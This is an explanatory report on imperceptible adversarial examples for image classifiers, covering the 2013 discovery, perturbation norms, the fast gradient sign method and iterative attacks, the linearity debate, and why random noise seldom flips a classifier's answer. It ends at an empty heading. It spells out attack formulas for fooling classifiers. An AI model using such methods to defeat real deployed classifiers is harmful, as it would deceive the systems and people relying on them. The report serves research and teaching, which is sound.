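# Imperceptible adversarial examples: does the oversensitivity of image classifiers matter when nobody is attacking?

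## What is an imperceptible adversarial example?

An imperceptible adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so slightly that a person comparing it with the original sees no difference, but an image classifier assigns it to a different class. An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed set of classes and gives a confidence for each. In the best-known case, a network that recognises a photograph of a panda labels the altered copy a gibbon. The classifier is oversensitive, meaning that its answer changes when nothing relevant to the right answer has changed.

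People disagree about whether the fault matters. These alterations are almost always computed on purpose, so some argue that they reveal little about how classifiers behave in ordinary use. Others reply that deliberate attackers are reason enough to worry, or that the fault suggests something is wrong with what networks learn.

### Images as points in a space

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 numbers in total. Each is usually a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers commonly rescale this range to 0 to 1, so that adjacent levels are 1/255 apart. An alteration to an image x, called a perturbation, is a second list r of the same length, and the altered image is x + r.

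The classifier is a function that turns x into a list of confidences, one per class, adding up to 1. Its answer is the class with the highest confidence. The loss measures how badly the classifier does on an image whose correct class is known. It is usually the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class, which is about 0.1 when that confidence is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%. Training adjusts the network's internal parameters to lower the loss over many labelled images. Someone looking for an adversarial example keeps those parameters fixed and adjusts the image instead.

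Both cases use the gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is again a list of 150,528 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding pixel value increases. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes the procedure with a picture of an aeroplane, which is changed slightly in the direction that increases the probability of "cat". This works because the network's confidences change smoothly with the pixel values. Even when a network is 99.9% confident in "aeroplane", changing a pixel shifts that confidence by a tiny amount, and the shift indicates which way to change the pixel even while the answer stays the same.

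Since every image is a list of 150,528 numbers, it is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each class, and the surface between regions of different classes is the decision boundary. An image's margin is its distance to the nearest point of the boundary. An image has an imperceptible adversarial example when the boundary is so close that a change too small to see can cross it.

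### The 2013 discovery

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that the margin around an ordinary photograph can be so narrow that a tiny change makes a network misclassify it. Until then, it seemed safe to assume that the margin was wide, because a tiny change doesn't alter what a picture shows, and a network that does well on new photographs should do at least as well on near-copies of those it gets right.

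They started from an image x and picked a wrong label l at will. They then looked for the perturbation r of smallest Euclidean length (the ordinary straight-line distance) that met two conditions: the classifier assigns x + r to class l, and every value in x + r stays between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid image. For a neural network the exact solution is out of reach in general, so they minimised a stand-in:

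c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is measured against the wrong label l, so it falls as the network grows more confident in l. The constant c sets how heavily changes to the picture are penalised. A large c keeps the perturbation tiny but may leave the label unchanged, while a small c changes the label but alters the picture more than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the value of c at which the label only just changed. For each c they ran a version of L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimisation routine, that keeps each pixel within its limits. The method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, so the distances it yields are upper bounds on the margin.

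Szegedy and colleagues got their most striking results with AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They showed a series of unrelated photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, beside altered copies that it labelled "ostrich" in every case. They had to magnify the perturbations tenfold to make them visible in print. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, and they stressed that they had chosen the examples at random, with no selection afterwards. If that figure is a root-mean-square difference, the measure they define for their other tests, pixel values typically changed by about 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 255.

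"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports finding such a perturbation for every image tested, on AlexNet and every other network studied, including small classifiers of handwritten digits with no hidden layers. The digits needed about ten times as much distortion as the AlexNet images, between 0.058 and 0.14 depending on the model. Many of the altered digits also fooled networks that had not been used to make them. These results were hard to reconcile with the networks' good scores on fresh test images. The only explanation offered was a guess that adversarial images are extremely improbable but lie close to almost every ordinary image.

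In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) credits Biggio and colleagues with independently finding, also in 2013, that gradients could guide such a search. NIST dates similar attacks on spam filters to 2004.

### Measuring the size of a change

Two measures of a perturbation's size are in common use. The Euclidean norm, or L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It can stay low when many pixels each change a little. The maximum norm, or L∞, is the largest change to any single value, regardless of how many values change. Researchers usually write the limit on a perturbation as ε. With the maximum norm, ε = 8/255 means that no value may change by more than eight levels on the 0–255 scale.

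Neither norm measures how noticeable a change is to people. If a 224 × 224 picture with a white left half and a black right half were shifted one pixel to the right, hardly anyone would notice. Yet a column of 224 pixels would go from black to white, changing 672 numbers (three per pixel) by the full range. By the maximum norm the change is 1, the largest possible and about 32 times a limit of 8/255. By the Euclidean norm it is √672, or roughly 26, whereas a distortion of 0.0065 spread over an image of this size comes to about 2.5. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) notes that for most photographs, too, a one-pixel shift is subtle to a person but large by any norm of this family.

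Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed a measure under which the shift is small. It measures how much brightness would have to move, and how far, to turn one image into the other. An attack that moved 10% of the brightness by one pixel cut a standard classifier's accuracy on small photographs from 94.7% to 3%. A limit on either of the usual norms would exclude many such perturbations.

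Norms also fail in the other direction, because a visible change can have a small norm. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of noise on a clean, even surface, which stands out at once. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give a starker example in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same Euclidean size as that change to the original, which produced a grainy picture of a goldfinch.

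If ε is small enough, no permitted change is visible, as Gilmer and colleagues accept, but a large norm does not show that a change is visible. A better formula for distance will not easily fix this. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to label any new image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

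In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) argues that researchers limit the norm of a change so that they can assume the image's original label still holds, and denies that invisibility was ever the purpose. Scoring a classifier on an altered image requires knowing the right answer, and asking people about every altered image is slow and expensive. On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing the class, even if the alteration is visible. Goodfellow prefers the maximum norm for the same reason and illustrates the choice with handwritten digits. By Euclidean distance, a certain 4 and a certain 9 are only 2.83 apart, while a 4 with heavy noise that doesn't change its class is 4.8 away from its clean version. The maximum norm puts these cases in the right order, since the noisy 4 differs from its original by 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits differs by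 0.76.

### Two definitions

The term "adversarial example" has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, used in the 2013 paper, it is a slightly altered copy of an image whose original the model classifies correctly. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) also uses the term this way, for an input that someone has "modified very slightly" to make a classifier err. The broad sense doesn't require an original image. OpenAI defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker "has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", which includes a stop sign covered in stickers as well as a doctored photo of a panda.

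Goodfellow, who coined the term as a co-author of the 2013 paper, now favours the broad sense, though he grants that the field has no agreed definition. One of his examples is an unaltered phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, for which a leading vision model returned only the tag "material". He counts it because he deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) rejected imperceptibility as a requirement because they wanted to know whether such images could mislead people, and an image that changes a person's answer has by definition changed what that person perceives.

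Official usage is closer to the narrow sense. NIST defines an adversarial example as a modified test sample that induces misclassification or misbehaviour, and describes it as similar to the original. This definition also requires the example to succeed, whereas Goodfellow's allows it to fail. He points out that if only successful examples counted, every model's error rate on them would be 100%, so the rate couldn't be used to compare defences.

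Under the broad definition, an attacker must have designed the input, so a photograph that nobody designed cannot be an adversarial example. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) nevertheless gave that name to 7,500 unmodified photographs. The researchers downloaded large numbers of pictures, discarded those that a standard network classified correctly, and picked clear images by hand from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after the network's filtering and 80 made the final set. A network that had no part in the filtering classified about 2% of the collection correctly, while ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on standard pictures of the same classes.

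They resolve the apparent contradiction by saying that real images "may be chosen adversarially", so the intent is in the choice of image, as with Goodfellow's apple. This is a fair reading of the broad sense, but the photographs don't fit the narrow one, because they aren't altered versions of other images and a person can see that many of them are odd. A classifier's failures on them are evidence about how it handles unusual scenes, so the argument over invisible changes needs separate evidence. From here on, this report uses the narrow sense unless it says otherwise.

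### Too sensitive and too invariant

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argue that networks are too sensitive to changes that are irrelevant to the task and also too invariant to changes that are relevant. The AlexNet ostriches are a case of oversensitivity. Excessive invariance means that a classifier keeps its answer when the right answer changes. For example, Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 of its 784 pixels, and classifiers with this fault still labelled it a 3.

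Jacobsen and colleagues produced a more extreme case with a network that can run backwards. It converts an image into as many numbers as the image has pixel values, without losing any information, and uses only the first 1,000 to choose among the ImageNet classes. They combined those 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first.

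When a norm defines what counts as a small change, reducing one of the two faults can worsen the other. Suppose the smallest change that turns a particular 3 into a 5 has size 0.35. A classifier that labels the 3 correctly and keeps that answer under every change up to 0.4 will call the 5 a 3. Tramèr and colleagues found this problem in a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They edited digits by hand within that limit until most of them looked like different digits to a panel of people. The classifier agreed with the panel on 12% of the edited images, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve.

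## How does the fast gradient sign method turn a panda into a gibbon?

Szegedy and colleagues found their perturbations by running an optimisation routine several times for each image. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced this search with a single formula, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount ε, depending on the gradient's sign at that pixel. The paper derives the formula from the idea that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave too much like linear models, an explanation that has held up less well than the formula.

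### Small changes that add up

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, its score is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Adding a perturbation η to the inputs gives a score of w·x + w·η, so the score changes by w·η whatever the original picture was. Suppose that no input may move by more than ε. The score then rises most if every input with a positive weight goes up by ε and every input with a negative weight goes down by ε. In symbols, η = ε·sign(w), where the sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. Each input adds ε times the size of its weight, and the total rise is

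ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign. The limit on each change stays the same however many inputs there are, but the total effect grows with n.

Andrej Karpathy's blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (2015) has a ten-input example that one can check by hand. Every weight is 1 or −1, and ε is 0.5. The table lists the five inputs with positive weights first.

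| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |
| Input | 3 | 2 | 1 | −4 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 5 | |
| Weight × input | 3 | 2 | 1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −5 | −3 |
| Altered input | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | |
| Weight × altered input | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −3.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −4.5 | 2 |

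The model converts a score s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of −3 gives the class a probability of about 5%, and a score of 2 gives it 88%. Each input contributed only 0.5 to the difference between the two scores.

A change of 0.5 is not tiny compared with inputs that range from −4 to 5. With more inputs, a much smaller ε produces the same rise in the score. The next table assumes that every weight is still 1 or −1 and that a rise of 5 is still enough to change the answer.

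| Number of inputs | Rise in score at ε = 0.5 | ε needed for a rise of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 784 (a 28 × 28 grey image) | 392 | 0.0064 |
| 3,072 (a 32 × 32 colour image) | 1,536 | 0.0016 |
| 150,528 (a 224 × 224 colour image) | 75,264 | 0.000033 |

Much of the argument depends on the assumption that a rise of 5 is still enough as the number of inputs grows, and critics later challenged that assumption.

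### From a linear model to a deep network

A deep network is not linear, but its loss changes almost linearly if the change to the image is small enough. Write the loss as J(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the network's parameters, x for the image and y for the correct class. For a small perturbation η,

J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇ₓJ

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The second term has the same form as w·η, with the gradient in place of the weights, so the same reasoning gives the best perturbation:

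η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ)

The method runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the correct class and finds the gradient with backpropagation, which is also used in training. It then takes the sign of each gradient entry, multiplies it by ε and adds the result to the image. If the approximation holds, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

Keeping only the signs discards how much each pixel matters. This doesn't weaken the attack, because the limit applies to each pixel value separately, so even a value with little influence can move by the full ε. Under a limit on the Euclidean norm, changing one pixel more would leave less room to change the others, and the best perturbation would be proportional to the gradient itself.

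For a linear model, the formula gives the most damaging perturbation exactly. For a network, how well it works depends on whether the straight-line approximation still holds at a distance of ε. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to hold because designers make networks nearly linear to make them easier to train. One common component, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from such parts consists of linear pieces.

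### The panda

The panda appears in the first figure of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, which uses GoogLeNet, a 2014 network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. GoogLeNet labels the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The pattern of signs, shown by itself, looks like coloured static, and the network labels it "nematode" (a kind of worm) with 8.2% confidence. Multiplying the pattern by ε = 0.007 and adding it to the photograph produces an image that still looks like the same panda, but GoogLeNet labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

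The formula only raises the loss for the correct class, panda, and doesn't refer to gibbons. The network then outputs whichever other class ends up with the highest score, which here is gibbon, even though it doesn't recognise a gibbon in the static itself.

The confidences show how little each pixel had to contribute. The network computes a score for each class and converts the scores to confidences, with the ratio of two confidences equal to e raised to the difference between their scores. Before the change, "gibbon" had a confidence of at most 42.3%, so its score was at least 0.3 below that of "panda". Afterwards, "panda" had at most 0.7%, so the score for "gibbon" was at least 4.9 higher. The perturbation therefore shifted the difference by at least about 5.2. GoogLeNet's standard input is 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, so the average contribution of each value could have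 been as small as 0.000035.

### Can an image file hold the change?

According to the caption of the panda figure, an ε of 0.007 matches the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixels to real numbers. That bit is one step on the 0–255 scale, which an ordinary file can store. But Elsayed and colleagues, including Goodfellow, write that the panda perturbation "cannot be saved in a standard png file" because it is smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range.

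Which remark is right depends on the scale to which GoogLeNet's software converted the pixels, which the 2014 paper does not give. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, one step would be 0.0039 and the perturbation would be 1.8 steps, which fits neither remark well. If they ran from −1 to 1, one step would be 2/255, or 0.0078, and the perturbation would be about 0.9 of a step. That is slightly below the smallest bit, so both remarks would be roughly true. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) gives −1 to 1 as the scale that one popular software library uses for Inception v3, a later relative of GoogLeNet.

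If this scale is right, and the original image has whole-number levels and is already the size the network expects, a pixel value of 120 becomes either 120.9 or 119.1, which rounds to 121 or 119. The file therefore stores a slightly larger perturbation than the exact one, with the same signs, that moves each value by one full level. If the loss is close to linear, the saved perturbation should be about 12% more effective than the exact one. The only values that would stay the same are those already at 0 or 255 that the perturbation pushes out of range.

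Software that drops the decimals would do more damage. It would turn 120.9 back into 120 and 119.1 into 119, removing every upward change and enlarging every downward one to a full step. If half the changes were upward and the two halves mattered equally, about 56% of the intended effect would remain. *DMS* (2024) lists dropping the decimals, rounding up and rounding to the nearest whole number as the usual conversions, and proposes using the gradient to choose which way to round each pixel.

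*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives direct evidence that changes this small can survive in a file. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value. This is stricter than allowing one step in either direction, because flipping the lowest bit of 120 can give 121 but never 119. They call such changes impossible to detect visually.

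Rounding is a bigger problem for attacks that look for the smallest possible perturbation. Bu and colleagues ran published attack tools at their default settings and measured how often the images still fooled the classifier after their pixel values were converted to whole numbers. For FGSM on handwritten digits, the success rate went from 98.61% to 98.58%. On ImageNet photographs, it fell from 100% to 10% for one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks and from 100% to 23% for DeepFool, both of which minimise the perturbation. The tools attacked different networks, so these figures don't rank the methods. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains that minimising attacks stop just past the decision boundary, so rounding can push the image back to the correct side. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε wherever the boundary lies, so the image often ends up well past it.

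### How often one step succeeds

Apart from the panda, Goodfellow and colleagues report results for small images and larger values of ε. MNIST contains 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. A softmax classifier computes one linear score per class, with no hidden layers. A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

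| Model | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A comparable maxout network gets about 1% of unaltered digits wrong. The method also raised the error rate of a logistic regression model, a simple linear classifier trained only to tell 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%.

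The changes to the digits are visible to anyone. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.25 shifts each one by about 64 of 255 levels. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that each pixel in these images amounts to "ink" or "no ink". A change of less than half the range doesn't turn one into the other, and people read the altered digits without difficulty. This justifies counting the classifier's answers as errors, but it means the digits test robustness to visible noise. The CIFAR-10 figure is harder to interpret because preprocessing had rescaled those images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. An ε of 0.1 is therefore about a fifth of the typical variation and does not translate directly into pixel levels.

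Kurakin and colleagues provided a better measure of what FGSM does with invisible changes by applying it to all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, with Inception v3 as the target. At the smallest setting, two levels out of 255, it halved the network's accuracy. The panda fairly illustrates what one step can do, but many photographs that the network classifies correctly withstand a step of that size.

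Larger steps helped the attack surprisingly little. Accuracy stayed about the same up to ε = 32, then fell slowly, approaching zero at 128, where people couldn't recognise the pictures either. If the loss rose linearly with step size, a step of 32 levels would raise it sixteen times as much as a step of two. Evidently the best direction at the original image is no longer a good one farther away from it.

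### Taking several steps

The obvious remedy is to take a small step, compute the gradient again at the new point and repeat. Kurakin and colleagues call this the basic iterative method. Starting from the original image X₀ = X, each round computes

Xₖ₊₁ = Clip(Xₖ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(Xₖ, y)))

where Clip pulls back any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from the original or left the range from 0 to 255. They set α to one level and the number of rounds to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. With ε = 8 this means ten rounds. Eight would be enough to reach the edge of the permitted range, and the other two leave some room for a pixel to change direction on the way. Since every step is a whole level, the result also survives saving, and Bu and colleagues found no loss at all for this method.

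The basic iterative method fooled the network more often than a single step for every ε below 48. It also did less visible damage to the picture at large ε, because it doesn't move every pixel by the maximum amount.

Both methods only push the image away from its correct class. Because many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar, the resulting mistake may be uninteresting, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore tried a version that pushes the image towards the class the network rated least likely for the original, so that a dog may be classified as an aeroplane. It changes the image in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss for that class, which raises the network's confidence in it. This version made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small values of ε.

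The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes projected gradient descent, a later method by Madry and colleagues that runs the same repeated step from many starting points within the permitted range around the image. Different starting points can lead to different adversarial examples, so a network that withstands one run may fail on another. A single step is therefore a weak test of a network's safety. Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the closest adversarial example.

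### Is linearity the cause?

The success of repeated steps complicates the explanation behind FGSM, because if the loss were exactly linear within the permitted range, one step would already be the best possible attack. But the claim was only that networks are linear enough to be vulnerable, and there is a fair amount of evidence for that.

Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a handwritten 4 steadily further along the FGSM direction and plotted a maxout network's ten class scores. The scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This counts against Szegedy and colleagues' guess that adversarial images are rare points scattered among ordinary ones, because the wrong answers should then have come and gone as ε increased.

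Linearity would also explain why different models make the same mistakes, since each may have learned roughly the same linear function. Goodfellow and colleagues computed adversarial images against a maxout network and gave them to two simpler models, a softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the RBF network, which is decidedly non-linear because its units respond only to inputs near a particular point. The RBF network got 55.4% of the images computed against itself wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that their hypothesis does not explain all the maxout network's mistakes or all the mistakes that the models share.

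Bubeck and colleagues later proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) that one gradient step is enough to fool most two-layer networks with random weights. It is enough because such networks are mostly linear over vast regions of the input space. Montanari and Wu extended the result to networks with more layers in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022). Both proofs assume random weights, so the results may not hold for trained networks.

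Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that the linearity hypothesis "appears to be true". That same month, Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed its central step in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They accept that the effect of a perturbation grows with the number of inputs, but point out that the original score does too. For example, if Karpathy's ten inputs are repeated to make 100, the score goes from −3 to −30. Reaching zero still takes a change of 0.3 per input, so the extra inputs don't make the model easier to fool.

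Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier on each size to separate 3s from 7s. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the test digits, the perturbation needed a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in each case, although the large images have about fifty times as many pixels. Enlargement is the most favourable case for their objection, because the new pixels repeat what the old ones contained. If the contributions of additional inputs mostly cancelled out in the original image, the score would stay small while εmn kept growing, and the 2014 argument would hold. So a large number of inputs can make a linear model fragile, but doesn't necessarily do so.

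They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the noise and gave equal weight to all the pixels on the right. Its answer changes only when the right half is more than halfway from black to white, and a person's answer would change then too.

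Their last objection is that the perturbations that fool linear models on MNIST are plainly visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, unlike the static added to the panda. Karpathy's post contains a partial answer. He trained a linear classifier on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, and fooled it by adding a fraction of the weights for another class, such as "goldfish". How visible the changes had to be depended on regularisation, a penalty during training that keeps the weights small. Virtually invisible changes could make a lightly penalised classifier 100% confident in a wrong class, but a heavily penalised one required noticeable changes. So linear models can have imperceptible adversarial examples, though the evidence comes from classifiers that were right on 3% of photographs at best.

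As an alternative to the linearity explanation, Tanay and Griffin propose that a decision boundary can tilt until it lies very close to the data without making the classifier less accurate. For example, a pixel in the corner of a digit image may be black, with a value of zero, in every training example. The classifier can then give it any weight without affecting the scores of those examples. If the weight is 100, brightening the pixel by 0.01 shifts the score by one point. The same can happen along any combination of pixels that hardly varies in natural images. Tanay and Griffin calculate a case in which the variance of the data is a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary by 72 degrees towards the low-variance direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) tilted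 a linear classifier of 3s and 7s in this way. The classifier performed equally well on natural digits, but smaller and smaller perturbations could fool it. All the versions were equally linear, so linearity cannot explain why some were easier to fool.

Experiments on deep networks also count against the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found that networks made more resistant by training on adversarial examples had a loss much closer to linear around the data than that of ordinary networks. Training networks directly for low curvature improved resistance to a similar degree. Qin and colleagues trained for local linearity in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) and obtained the most resistant CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers of the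 time. If too much linearity were the cause, making networks more linear should have made them less resistant.

The formula εmn may reconcile these findings, because it includes the size of the weights as well as their number. When a network's loss is nearly linear, it can rise by at most about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. A network can therefore be both linear and resistant, provided that sum is small. When the sum is large, a tiny change can do great harm, and linearity makes the harmful direction easy to find in one step. On this reading, Goodfellow and colleagues explained why adversarial examples are so easy to compute, but not why training leaves the loss so steep. Nobody has settled that question. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, a 2020 survey, lists linearity and boundary tilting among other hypotheses and reports that none is universally accepted.

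## Why does random noise so rarely have the same effect?

FGSM gets its direction from the network's own gradient. Sensor noise, dust and file compression have no such guide, and Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial images as inputs "unlikely to occur naturally". The argument for this goes as follows:

1. An invisible perturbation changes a classifier's answer only if it lines up with a particular direction, the one that leads to a nearby decision boundary.
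2. Nature does not choose disturbances with the classifier in view.
3. In a space of many dimensions, a direction that nobody chose is almost perpendicular to any given direction.
4. Natural disturbances too small to see therefore almost never change an answer.

The claim about perpendicular directions is mathematically true, and experiments with random noise broadly support the conclusion. The argument is weaker when extended to blur, lighting and compression, which are not random noise.

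### Why an unchosen direction is almost perpendicular

Take a linear model with score w·x, and toss a coin for each input to decide whether it goes up or down by ε. The score changes by

ε(±w₁ ± w₂ ± … ± wₙ)

The average change is zero, since each term is as likely to be positive as negative. To find its typical size, square the sum and take the average. Products of two different weights cancel out because the coin tosses are independent, which leaves ε²(w₁² + … + wₙ²). The square root of this is the typical change, and it can be set beside the effect of choosing every sign to suit the weights:

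random signs: ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²) = ε‖w‖₂

chosen signs: ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

If all the weights have the same size, the chosen perturbation changes the score √n times as much as a random one typically does, or 388 times as much for an image with 150,528 inputs. If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s, their average absolute value is s√(2/π), so ‖w‖₁ is about ns√(2/π) and ‖w‖₂ is about s√n. The ratio is then √(2n/π), or about 310, even though both perturbations change every pixel value by exactly ε. The gap is smaller if a few weights are much larger than the rest, and it disappears if the model uses only one input.

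The cosine of the angle between the random perturbation and w is typically 1/√n, or 0.0026, so the two are within about 0.15 degrees of perpendicular. If the weights are Gaussian, the angle between the FGSM perturbation and w is only about 37 degrees.

In Karpathy's ten-input example, the score starts at −3, and changing each input by 0.5 in the chosen direction raises it by 5. Only 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations of directions make the score positive, so choosing the directions by coin toss would succeed 1.1% of the time. The next table keeps the starting score at −3 and all weights at 1 or −1, but shrinks the change per input, ε, as the number of inputs grows, so that the chosen change always raises the score by 5.

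| Number of inputs | Chosen change in score | Typical random change | Rise needed (3) divided by typical random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 784 | 5 | 0.18 | 17 |
| 3,072 | 5 | 0.09 | 33 |
| 150,528 | 5 | 0.013 | 233 |

With ten inputs, random noise set by coin tosses can, by luck, have the same effect as an attack. With the 784 inputs of a small grey image, this would take a deviation 17 times the typical size, which effectively never happens.

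### The chance of crossing a boundary

The same reasoning gives the probability that noise changes an answer. Suppose that the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance d, and add to each pixel value an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. If u is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, scaled to length 1, that part is

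u₁η₁ + u₂η₂ + … + uₙηₙ

A sum of independent Gaussian numbers is itself Gaussian, and the variance of this one is σ²(u₁² + … + uₙ²), which equals σ² because u has length 1. So the push towards the boundary has standard deviation σ however many pixels there are, while the noise as a whole has a length of about σ√n. The image crosses the boundary when the push exceeds d, and the probability of that is

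Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z.

The perturbations of the AlexNet photographs of 2013, a typical case, had a length of about 2.5 by the earlier estimate. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.0065 is equally strong, but d/σ is 388, so the chance of crossing the boundary is about 1 in 10³²⁶⁹⁰. The boundary may be closer than estimated, but even at a tenth of the distance, the chance would be about 1 in 10³²⁹.

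Random noise is more likely to change the classifier's answer when an image is very close to a boundary. Suppose d is 0.01 and σ is 1/255, so that the noise typically moves each pixel value by one level. Then d/σ is 2.55, and the chance that the noise changes the answer is 0.5%. If a camera captured thirty frames a second, each with fresh noise, the answer would flip about once every six seconds. At d = 0.002, the chance is 30%. Whether invisible noise matters therefore depends on how many images are this close to a boundary.

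Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove a similar result for noise drawn evenly from a ball of radius R around the image. The chance of landing beyond a flat boundary at distance d is at most

½(1 − d²/R²)ⁿᐟ²

When the ball's radius is ten times the distance to the boundary, this limit is 48% for a classifier with ten inputs. It falls to about 1 in 10 million for a 32 × 32 colour image and about 1 in 10³²⁹ for a 224 × 224 colour image.

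Real decision boundaries are curved, but the result still holds if they curve gently. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that an image moving in a random direction must typically travel about √n times its margin to reach a flat or nearly flat boundary. They measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side. For a single random direction, their theorem requires the ball's radius to be at least 5n times the margin, or about 750,000 times for a 224 × 224 colour image. The condition is demanding, but they found that the estimates were very accurate for the deep networks they tested. Sutton and colleagues extended their own result to boundaries that rise and fall around a plane, provided their slope is limited.

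### Experiments with random and chosen changes

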